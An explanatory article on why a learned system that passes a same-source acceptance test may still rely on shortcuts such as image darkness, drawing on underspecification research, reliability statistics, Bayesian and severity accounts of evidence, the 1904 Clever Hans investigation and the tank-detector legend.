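# Why passing acceptance tests can raise false confidence in learned systems

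## Acceptance tests and how a learned system can pass one for the wrong reason

An acceptance test is a test whose result determines whether someone buys, approves or releases a system. Buyers run such tests on trucks, aircraft and flight software, and now also on learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include software that screens scans for cancer or picks out vehicles in aerial images. A learned system can pass by relying on something that happens to accompany the right answer in the test material, such as the weather in a set of photographs. The score is then real, but the buyer draws the wrong conclusion from it, and the system fails wherever that pattern is missing.

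### What an acceptance test consists of

The field's standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), defines acceptance criteria as the criteria a system must satisfy before a customer or other authorised body will accept it. Acceptance testing is the formal testing that lets the customer decide whether to accept the system. In practice, this involves a requirement, a test, a threshold and a decision. In the process described in *SWE-034*, a page of NASA's software handbook, the customer and developer agree on the criteria early in the project, and a team runs the tests and compares the results with the expected ones. If the results match, or fall within a tolerance both sides agreed on beforehand, the software passes. Otherwise, the customer rejects it or accepts it on conditions.

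Acceptance has legal effects that are hard to undo. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rules, it is the act by which the government takes ownership of the goods (*Subpart 46.1*) and acknowledges that they conform to the contract (*46.501 General*). A decision of the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA) quotes the inspection clause from a contract for army trucks, whose tests included a 20,000-mile reliability run. The clause made acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or where the contract provided otherwise. A buyer who later found that a learned system had passed because of the weather would presumably have to argue that the defect was latent, meaning that a reasonable inspection would have missed it.

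### From "it passed" to "it works"

No test covers every situation, so every acceptance decision relies on an inference from the cases the testers tried to the cases they did not. How safe that inference is depends on what else they know about the system.

A pump controller's specification might call for an alarm above 8 bar. A tester tries 7.9 bar and gets silence, tries 8.1 and gets an alarm, then finds the line of source code that compares the pressure with 8. From the trials and that line, the tester can work out what the controller should do at every other pressure. Real programs are much longer and reviewers miss things, so even hand-written software can pass a test and still be wrong. But reviewers can compare the code directly with the specification because both use the same quantities. This is why the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled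 Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats hand-written AI, such as expert systems and grammar checkers, as "just software" that needs no special test methods.

A learned system's behaviour is determined by a long list of numbers, hundreds of millions in some computer-vision models, and the individual numbers generally have no plain meaning in terms of the task. The Department of Defense concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such systems. Comprehensive testing requires that testers can describe the conditions in which the system will operate, infer its behaviour between the points they tested, and extend the results beyond those points. For an aircraft, physics supports all of this and even predicts where the behaviour stops being smooth, near the speed of sound. No comparable theory exists for most learned models, and a bad failure can lie between two test points that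 both went well. The department's guidebook says in its advice on contracts that extending test results to new conditions depends on whether the system's decisions were "made for the right reasons", and that acceptable outcomes alone do not settle this.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) finds that the US Air Force's test process has served most weapon systems well for about 70 years but fails for AI. This is mostly because the process runs in long, separate phases, which are too slow for learned models that need constant retraining. A model that passes a test by relying on the wrong thing is a separate problem, which would remain even if nobody changed the model after the test.

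### Training data and the same-source test

Most of these systems learn from labelled examples, called training data. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the right answer, such as "vehicle" or "no vehicle". A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system's numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The algorithm has no access to the developer's intentions, so the system can learn to rely on any pattern in the inputs that predicts the labels.

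A high score on the training examples is weak evidence that a system will work on new ones, since a lookup table would also score well. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them for testing. The Department of Defense gives 10 to 30 per cent as the usual share and tells testers to check that the held-back examples are statistically similar to the training examples. A same-source test uses held-back examples that were collected in the same way as the training examples. It is the standard test in machine learning and often serves as the acceptance test.

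In technical terms, training and test examples are "drawn from the same distribution". It is as if each photograph and its label were on a ticket in an urn, and the developer drew some tickets for training and others for the test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) specifies that the process that generates the data and the process that samples from it must both be identical for the two sets. In practice, developers achieve this by splitting one collection at random. The condition is usually abbreviated as "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

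Such a test does give a guarantee, of a limited kind. Call the urn *P*, the system *f*, and the penalty for a wrong answer ℓ. The quantity that the test estimates is the average penalty over everything in the urn:

R_P(f) = E_(x,y)~P [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good result as a contract about the system's aggregate performance on future data from *P*. The contract does not cover data from any other distribution, and the buyer cannot tell from the score whether the data the system will meet in use resembles *P*. Geirhos and colleagues think that it rarely does in real settings, and they quote another researcher who calls the assumption that it does "the big lie in machine learning".

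### Two hundred photographs

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A buyer wants a system that reports whether a photograph of woodland contains a vehicle. The developer takes 100 photographs with a vehicle, all on one day, and 100 without, all on another. The day with the vehicle happens to be overcast and the other sunny. The developer shuffles each hundred, trains the system on half of it and keeps the other half for the acceptance test, so that the test has 50 photographs with a vehicle and 50 without. The threshold is 95 right answers out of 100. The system gets all 100 right and the buyer accepts it. (The set-up follows a much-told story about a tank detector, probably an urban legend according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.)

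Several quite different things can go wrong with a system like this, and people often run them together.

Training might have produced a system that only memorised the answer for each training photograph. It would have to guess on new ones, so it would get about 50 of the 100 test photographs right and miss the threshold by a wide margin. The same-source test is meant to catch this, and it does so well. The buyer in the example can be confident that the system did not just memorise.

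Or the system might measure how dark the picture is and answer "vehicle" when it is dark. All the test photographs with a vehicle come from the overcast day and all the empty ones from the brighter day, so this rule gets every one of them right. The rule works on photographs that weren't used in training, but it has nothing to do with vehicles, and on the next overcast morning the system will report a vehicle in an empty wood. The same-source test cannot catch this, even with a thousand more photographs from the same two days, because the training and test photographs share the same coincidence between vehicles and weather.

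Darkness is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer in the available data but not in general, and that a system relies on. The modern usage comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who apply the word to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They call the feature such a rule uses a "shortcut feature". To produce a shortcut deliberately, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape. At least three rules would have passed the test with the same arrangement (go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the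 moons were smaller), and the test could not distinguish between them. This is a toy example built to make the point, and which shortcut a system takes depends on the system as well as the data. A footnote in the paper says that a convolutional network, the type then usual for images, could not have taken this particular shortcut because its design prevents it.

A third possibility is that the system does recognise vehicles by their shape, but the army later buys a new model of truck or the buyer replaces the camera. Accuracy falls, and from the outside this looks just like the failure on the overcast morning. However, the vehicle recogniser was sound when the buyer accepted it and its test result only later became outdated, whereas the darkness detector was already faulty on the day of the test. Testing the detector on an empty wood under cloud that same week would have revealed the fault.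 The Department of Defense sensibly recommends tracking a system after fielding to guard against later changes, but if the system relies on a shortcut, this means that users find the fault after the buyer has paid.

Finally, the test may measure the wrong thing. Suppose the system recognizes vehicles by shape but wrongly reports one in every fiftieth empty scene. On a test where half the photographs contain vehicles, it scores about 99 out of 100 and passes. If only one photograph in a thousand contains a vehicle in actual use, the system will raise about 20 false alarms for every vehicle it finds, and a guard will soon switch it off. The system uses suitable features, but its accuracy on the test was not what the buyer needed to know. The Department of Defense gives a more extreme example of a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and is right 99.99999 per cent of the time.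 The department warns that using the wrong metric can do more harm than using none.

### Spurious success

When a system passes and its right answers came from a shortcut and not from the ability that the test was meant to measure, the pass is a spurious success. The term describes the pass, and it allows of degrees. A system may go by darkness in most photographs and by shape in the rest, in which case part of its score is sound. Learned systems have no monopoly on this either. Geirhos and colleagues relate that rats in a laboratory appeared to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, which was odd given how poor their colour vision is, until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint and the ability disappeared. (The source is one researcher's recollection, so the details may not bear much weight.)

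The literature uses several related terms. *Spurious correlation* usually means the coincidence in the data, whether or not any system exploits it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls it the "Clever Hans effect" when a system exploits the coincidence, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Confounder* is the most confusing term because it is used in two senses. In the strict sense it is a common cause, which in this example is the choice of day, since that determined both whether a vehicle was present and how dark the picture was. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that many machine-learning papers instead use the word for the shortcut feature itself, here the darkness. The same survey notes that shortcuts can also arise without a confounder in the strict sense, so looking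 for common causes will not find all of them.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) finds that even foundation models, which have billions of parameters and train on vast and varied data, pick up features that have no causal bearing on the task. The problem is therefore not limited to small models or careless data collection.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on what the system is for. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink is useful for sorting an archive of old photographs by diagnosis. It may even carry information that the rest of the image lacks, since the doctor may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show. But it is useless to a system meant to help make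 the diagnosis, because nobody will have drawn it yet. The ink's correlation with the label in the archive is the same whichever use is intended. Similarly, darkness is an excellent cue for anyone who only wants to sort the two hundred photographs into their two piles.

Researchers do not fully agree on the standard, either. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 287 papers and found four grounds for calling a correlation spurious, with some papers using more than one. The correlation does not generalise to new data (44 per cent of the papers), it is not relevant to the task (36 per cent), it does harm (28 per cent), or a human would not use it (18 per cent). If a faint texture in a scan marks the disease in every hospital but no radiologist notices it, it is spurious by the human standard but not by the first. For an acceptance decision the first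 standard seems the right one, since the buyer is paying for performance in use, and Geirhos and colleagues remark that in medicine one may want a system to do better than people. But testers can apply that standard only once someone specifies the conditions the system must generalise to. The requirement "detects vehicles in photographs" leaves open whether darkness is a shortcut, but adding "in any weather, at any season, at sites the developer has not visited" settles the question and identifies the conditions to test.

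### Evidence that can expose a shortcut

The buyer of the vehicle detector has a score of 100 out of 100 and two explanations that fit it equally well. Choosing between them requires other kinds of evidence. Theory can help establish the most that a given kind of pass could prove, including when systems score the same on the same-source test but behave differently elsewhere (underspecification). Case reports record past failures and the systems involved. A partial-input control removes the evidence that the task should need. If a strip of sky from each photograph is enough to score 100, the test can be passed without seeing a vehicle. Testing in a held-out context uses a place, time, sensor or population that contributed nothing to training, such as a third day with both kinds of scene. A counterfactual probe changes one detail and checks how the answer responds, for example by erasing the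 vehicle and leaving the clouds. The stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues describe include versions of the last two methods, called "shifted" and "contrastive" evaluations, and a simpler check that compares scores between subgroups of the ordinary test set. Investigators can also look inside the system for signs of what it responds to. Experience in use tests the system under the conditions that matter, but only after the decision to accept it.

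## What a passed test can and cannot prove

### The ceiling on the failure rate

A perfect score on a same-source test does put a ceiling on the failure rate. Suppose that a system answers wrongly on a share p of the cases in the urn, and that a tester draws n cases independently. The chance of meeting no failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which n clean trials in a row would happen only one time in twenty:

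(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. With 300 clean trials the ceiling on the failure rate is 1 per cent, and with the vehicle detector's 100 photographs it is 3 per cent. If the detector had only just met its threshold, with 95 right out of 100, the ceiling would be about 10 per cent.

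The ceiling applies only to further cases from the same population as the test cases, so n depends on what the tester counts as a trial. The detector was tested on 100 new photographs, which makes n 100 for further photographs from those two days. But both days had also supplied training photographs, so the test contained no new day. For photographs from other days, n is zero and the rule gives no ceiling.

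Even when test cases are drawn from the right population, this kind of test cannot practically demonstrate very high reliability. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical target for aircraft controls. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester who ran one copy until it failed would wait 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years. Testing is quicker when the system seldom has to act. If it receives one input a day in use and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls to 1.32 years. Testing an image classifier may not be this fast, because somebody has to establish the right answer for every trial, and Butler and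 Finelli warn that this can make a trial much slower than the program itself.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t0 hours without failing, the observer should give it a probability of t0/(t0 + t) of running another t hours without failing. This probability is one half when t equals t0, so the observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program even odds of running another billion.

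The alternative is to bring in confidence from outside the test. To have even odds on a million hours after a thousand-hour test, the observer must believe more or less the whole claim before testing. A developer's track record doesn't supply that much confidence. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the observer again began with no opinion, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.9 after eight successes. Starting with "no opinion" also involves a choice. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that when no failure has occurred, different supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting advice.

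Littlewood and Strigini also wrote that they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how the demands of the two environments differed. This limitation matters more for learned systems than the arithmetic does.

### Three explanations of one pass

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much the score of 100 out of 100 should change the buyer's beliefs about the vehicle detector. Before the test, the buyer considers three possibilities. The system may have learned to recognise vehicles (probability 0.3), learned a shortcut such as darkness (0.2), or learned nothing useful, for instance because it only memorised the training photographs (0.5). These starting probabilities, called priors, are illustrative.

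Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of a pass under that explanation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A vehicle recogniser and a darkness detector both pass with probability 1. A system that guesses needs at least 95 correct answers out of 100, and the probability of that is far below one in a billion billion, so it can be treated as zero.

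P(vehicle | pass) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.6

P(shortcut | pass) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.4

Passing the test doubles the probability that the system recognises vehicles, but it also doubles the probability that it relies on a shortcut. Both rise only because the test rules out the possibility that the system is useless. The odds that it recognises vehicles rather than relying on a shortcut are 3 to 2 both before and after the test. Another thousand photographs from the same two days would not change these odds, because either kind of system would pass again.

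Now suppose that the buyer tests the detector in a held-out context: a third day, with vehicles in some scenes and not in others, all under the same sky. A darkness detector has perhaps a 5 per cent chance of passing, while a vehicle recogniser still passes. After a second pass,

P(vehicle | both passes) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97

A sound recogniser may not always cope with a new day. If it passes only 80 per cent of the time, a pass still raises the probability of "vehicle" to 0.96. A failure becomes harder to interpret, however, because it leaves that probability at 0.24 instead of zero.

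Passing a second test in a new context adds little or no evidence if the same cue is present there. If the developer goes to another wood, hundreds of miles away, and again photographs the vehicles on a dull day and the empty scenes on a bright one, a darkness detector passes with probability 1. The buyer's probability that the system detects vehicles therefore stays at 0.6. If the coincidence is weaker and a darkness detector passes half the time, the second pass raises that probability only to 0.75.

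There may also be more than one shortcut. Perhaps the photographer stood closer whenever there was a vehicle to photograph, and did so again on the third day. A model relying on camera distance would then be certain to pass the third day's test, while one relying on darkness would have a 0.05 chance. If the 0.4 probability is split equally between these two shortcuts, the second pass raises the probability of "vehicle" to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1), or about 0.74.

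The result depends on the prior. The table again uses the assumptions that a sound recogniser always passes and that the shortcut passes the second test 5 per cent of the time.

| Prior: vehicle / shortcut / nothing useful | "Vehicle" after the same-source pass | "Vehicle" after the held-out pass too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.20 / 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 0.45 / 0.05 / 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 / 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
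| 0.01 / 0.20 / 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

A buyer who already felt sure that the system had learned something (the last row) gains no information from the same-source test. A buyer who thinks the task is nearly impossible should still be undecided after both passes. In every row, the same-source test leaves the odds between vehicle and shortcut unchanged, and the held-out test multiplies them by 20.

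### Severity and the Bayesian reply

A buyer may not want to base the decision on invented priors. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has an account of evidence that normally doesn't use them. According to Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data warrant a hypothesis only if it agrees with the data and, with high probability, would not have passed the test so well if it were false. That probability is the test's severity. It measures how thoroughly the test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

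In the photograph example, severity depends on the fault being tested for. The same-source test would almost certainly have exposed a system that had only memorised its training photographs, so its severity against that fault is close to 1, but its severity against reliance on darkness is 0. The test on the third day, under one sky, has a severity of 0.95 against reliance on darkness but, if the photographer keeps to the old habit, 0 against reliance on camera distance. Any of these faults would make it false that the detector relies on the vehicle, so that claim has been tested only as severely as the fault that the tests are least likely to catch.

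The usual Bayesian measure of evidence is the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under a rival. Mayo objects that the two hypotheses need not cover all the possibilities. One white swan gives infinitely strong support to "90 per cent of swans are white" over "all swans are black", yet it does almost nothing to exclude 30 or 60 per cent. A buyer can make the same mistake with an acceptance test. If the buyer compares "recognises vehicles" only with "guesses", a score of 100 favours the first by more than a billion billion to one, but the calculation doesn't take darkness into account.

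The swan example comes from the Bayesian side. van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, use it to argue that no test is severe in itself, only in relation to a stated alternative. They concede that a Bayes factor comes out the same whether or not the test was severe, and they locate severity earlier, in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. A good design has a high expected evidential value, which they measure as the average size of the logarithm of the Bayes factor over all the results that might occur:

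E|log BF| = Σ p(y) · |log BF(y)|, summed over the possible results y

Van Dongen and colleagues also object that Mayo's calculation ignores context. In one of her examples, a water plant's cooling system leaks into the surrounding ecosystem, and a water temperature of 153 degrees Fahrenheit counts as an emergency. If 100 readings average 152 with a standard error of 1, the claim that the true temperature exceeds 153 has a severity of only 0.16. That figure is the same whether the water is normally at 150 degrees or at 100, although anyone would sound the alarm if it were normally at 100. The objection seems to conflate how hot the water is with whether to act. But a buyer has to act too, so severity alone cannot settle whether to accept a system.

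The two accounts agree on the vehicle detector. A vehicle recogniser and a darkness detector are both certain to pass the same-source test, so the Bayes factor between them is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The test's expected evidential value is therefore 0, as is its severity against darkness. A pass on the third day gives a Bayes factor of 20, which is strong evidence on the scale van Dongen and colleagues use, and Mayo's severity is 0.95. On both accounts, the buyer should pay for the third day before paying for more photographs from the first two. Neither method can identify camera distance as a possible problem, because somebody has to think of it first.

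The two sides disagree about repeated attempts. A detector that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of passing a test that requires 95 or more correct out of 100. With twenty attempts, each on fresh photographs, it has about a 70 per cent chance of passing at least once. Both sides would object if the developer reported only the pass. But suppose the developer adds photographs one at a time, stops as soon as the running score looks good enough, and reports all of them. The Bayes factor depends only on the photographs, so the stopping rule does not affect it. The rule matters a great deal to Mayo, because the procedure can make a pass likely even for a poor system. A buyer can avoid the disagreement by fixing the number of photographs and attempts in the contract.

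### Equal scores, different systems

So far the 0.6 and 0.4 have expressed a buyer's uncertainty about a single system, but they can also describe differences among real systems. D'Amour and colleagues ran the same training procedure repeatedly on the same data and got systems with practically equal same-source scores that behaved differently elsewhere. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many such systems. Selecting on the score alone then means picking one of them arbitrarily.

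The paper's simplest illustration is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If cases grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 fit the data. Under the standard model, about 15 per cent of the population is ill at the peak if the infection lasts 10 days, and about 1.5 per cent if it lasts 2. In the paper's own simulation, the peaks differ by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depends on the value of D from which the fitting program happened to start.

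Underspecification is a different problem from the surgical ink in the skin-cancer archive, where a system had to use the ink to get the best possible score. D'Amour and colleagues call that a structural failure, and they would expect identically trained systems to share it. In an underspecified case, a sound system could score just as well as one with a shortcut, but nothing in the training steers towards the sound one. The two hundred photographs are an example, since shape and darkness both give a perfect score.

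To look for underspecification in practice, the researchers trained each model many times, changing only an arbitrary choice, usually the random seed. The seed is the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, such as the initial values of the model's parameters. They first confirmed that the copies scored similarly on the same-source test, then gave them stress tests. For object recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT. These copies shared one initial round of training on a much bigger collection and differed only in the final stage. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which contains digitally degraded versions of the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy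 in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet copies vary in accuracy more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. The spread in accuracy is much smaller on ObjectNet, but two ResNet copies still give different answers on 51 per cent of its images, compared with about 25 per cent of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. The larger model does better on every test, but its copies still vary in accuracy.

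The medical results are smaller in scale and closer to an acceptance decision. Ten systems for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random initial values at the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more from system to system on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Small samples scatter more, and the new camera supplied only 287 images against 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers found the extra spread larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.007). The same kind of check gave weaker evidence for a classifier of skin conditions. Accuracy by skin type varied between copies of the classifier, but the variation looked systematic for only one of the four skin types checked (p = 0.03), and the researchers call that result exploratory.

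The language experiment bears most directly on shortcuts. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then compared how similar each version rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The gap between the two ratings followed the actual share of women in each profession fairly closely in some versions (a correlation of 0.7) and only loosely in others (0.3). A version's accuracy was only weakly related to how much it relied on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly.

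A study of hospital records found a similar result. Fifteen versions of a system that predicts acute kidney injury had close scores on the ordinary test. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients. In a preliminary trial, a version trained without any time stamps scored just as well on the ordinary test, so at least that part of the reliance on hospital routine did not improve accuracy.

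A stress test result applies only to the particular system tested. If the developer retrains it with the same code and data, a buyer can't rely on the earlier result, even if the new version scores the same on test data from the same source as the training data. Passing one stress test also doesn't predict much about another, since D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between them. Their finding concerns systems whose same-source scores are about equal. They accept that across models of very different quality, better same-source scores tend to go with better scores elsewhere.

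Training several copies also lets the buyer check the priors. If six out of ten copies pass on the third day and four fail, the 0.6 is no longer a guess. However, agreement between copies is weaker evidence than it looks. Darkness may be so much easier to learn than the shape of a vehicle that every copy learns it, in which case all ten would agree and be wrong about the next overcast morning.

Later work has mostly built on these results. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies them to claims that one medical-imaging model beats another. Earlier research had estimated that 86 per cent of classification papers and 53 per cent of segmentation papers (segmentation means outlining structures in an image) carried more than a 5 per cent risk that the claimed advantage was false. That estimate left out the variation between seeds, and including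 it means that such claims need more evidence. A buyer choosing between two bidders on a narrow difference in score also needs more evidence, because a different seed might have reversed the order. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses a prostate cancer case study to examine a remedy, which is to build clinicians' experience into a prediction model, at different degrees of underspecification. This follows D'Amour and colleagues' suggestion that if the data leave several systems tied, developers can use knowledge from outside the data to choose between them without necessarily lowering the same-source score.

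## Historical cases: Clever Hans, the tank story and early target recognition

The calculations for the vehicle detector assumed that the buyer already suspected it of relying on darkness or camera distance. In a well-documented case from 1904, thirteen examiners looked for the shortcut used by a horse, Clever Hans, and did not find it.

### What the 1904 commission certified

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching his horse Hans with a counting frame, written numerals and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He appeared to read German, tell the time and pick the wrong note out of a chord, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst recorded the case in full in *Clever Hans* (1911), which has an introduction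 by his senior colleague Carl Stumpf.

The best evidence that Hans was not performing a circus trick, as many sceptics suspected, was that he also answered people other than von Osten. A zoologist named Schillings, who had played no part in training Hans, arrived as a sceptic in July 1904. He changed his mind after Hans, in effect, passed his test by answering correctly while von Osten was away.

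That September, thirteen men met on two days to decide whether von Osten was using tricks, meaning intentional help from the questioner. They included the circus manager Paul Busch, a zoo director, a veterinarian and two professors. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, while Busch watched his behaviour as a whole. Hans correctly gave dates, did sums and counted rings. Busch then watched another series of tests alone. On the second day, other men asked the questions while von Osten stood back to back with them, bent over so that the horse could not see him. Hans still made very few mistakes.

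The commission also tried questions whose answers the questioner did not know. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten came in and asked for a calculation using it. In five trials Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst later thought the horse might have been responding to somebody else in the courtyard who had the number in mind.

The commission unanimously ruled out deliberate signs under the conditions of the test. It also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", and recommended a scientific investigation. Many people concluded that experts had certified that the horse could think, although the commission had taken no position on that.

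The commission reasoned soundly about familiar signs. Busch knew the signals that trainers use and would have spotted one whether or not von Osten meant to give it. But he could not be relied on to notice a signal that no trainer had ever used. Stumpf half expected some faint nasal whisper, because he could not believe that a horse would see a movement that a circus manager had missed. In Mayo's terms, the inspection was a severe test for the usual tricks but barely tested for cues too small for the examiners to notice.

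### Withholding the answer and blocking the view

Pfungst, working with Stumpf in October and November 1904, began with an experiment he could run without guessing the cue. If Hans worked out the answers himself, it should not matter whether anyone else knew them. The experimenters showed Hans cards that nobody else could see. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number in his ear, so only Hans heard both. They alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on fatigue or a bad mood.

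| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Using a questioner who does not know the answer works as a control only if nobody else present knows it. Hans got four of fourteen calendar questions right even though the questioner did not know the dates, but the horse's keeper was there and turned out to have known those four.

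Von Osten explained such failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner was ignorant, and would lose respect for him and play pranks. This explanation fits the table as well as a hidden cue does, but it does not fit the next experiment, in which the questioner always knew the answer and Hans wore blinders. The questioner stood either in or out of the horse's sight, and the experimenters counted separately the trials in which they could not tell whether Hans had seen him.

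| Blinders | Questioner not seen | Unclear | Questioner seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (15 cm square) | 6% of 35 correct | 18% of 11 | 89% of 56 |
| Small | 24% of 25 correct | 72% of 39 | 82% of 44 |

The large blinders gave a clear result. Discomfort cannot explain Hans's failures when he could not see the questioner, since he did well in the same blinders whenever he could. The small blinders show how easily an imperfect control can mislead. Hans strained to look round the edges, and in more than a third of the trials nobody could be sure whether he had succeeded. Von Osten counted these unclear trials as ones in which the horse could not see. On that count, Hans was right about 53 per cent of the time without seeing anyone, which would wrongly suggest that he did not need to see the questioner.

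Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Schillings and the other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it, so Hans's success with a new examiner had proved little.

To confirm the explanation, Pfungst produced the movements on purpose. When he simply lowered his head, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Pfungst could also explain why Hans tapped faster for large numbers. The lower a questioner bent, the faster Hans tapped, and von Osten bent lower when he expected a long count. Admirers had taken the faster tapping as a sign that the horse knew how far he had to go.

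Von Osten had done experiments too, and they came out as he predicted. He believed that Hans could hear questions he spoke only inwardly. In 20 trials he blocked the supposed sound, for instance with ear-muffs or by closing his own nose and mouth, and Hans got 95 per cent of them wrong. In 28 trials in which he thought the sound could get through, Hans made no mistakes. Pfungst repeated both kinds of trial and, to von Osten's astonishment, got some correct answers with the sound blocked. Pfungst attributed the original result to autosuggestion. Presumably von Osten moved his head differently when he expected Hans to fail, and so produced the results that convinced him.

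Some of Hans's defenders might argue that the experiments had spoiled him, but Stumpf answered that the horse still did fractions for von Osten as brilliantly as before. Stumpf also took the case as support for the old view that animals, at least up to the hoofed mammals, cannot think in concepts, but this conclusion was weaker. Von Osten rewarded correct answers, and Hans could earn the reward by watching a man's head. The experiments establish what Hans learned under those conditions, but not what a horse might learn from a teacher who kept perfectly still.

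### The tank story

The tank story is machine learning's version of Clever Hans, but nobody has been able to show that it happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using 200 photographs divided the same way as the vehicle detector's, and the network gets the same perfect score. The Pentagon then tests the network on photographs of its own and finds it no better than chance, because it had learned to recognise cloudy weather.

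Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many versions of the tank story and looked for an original report. The earliest printed version Branwen found is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. They called it a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold the story in a book the same year. A similar story had appeared in a television documentary in November 1991, and one person remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

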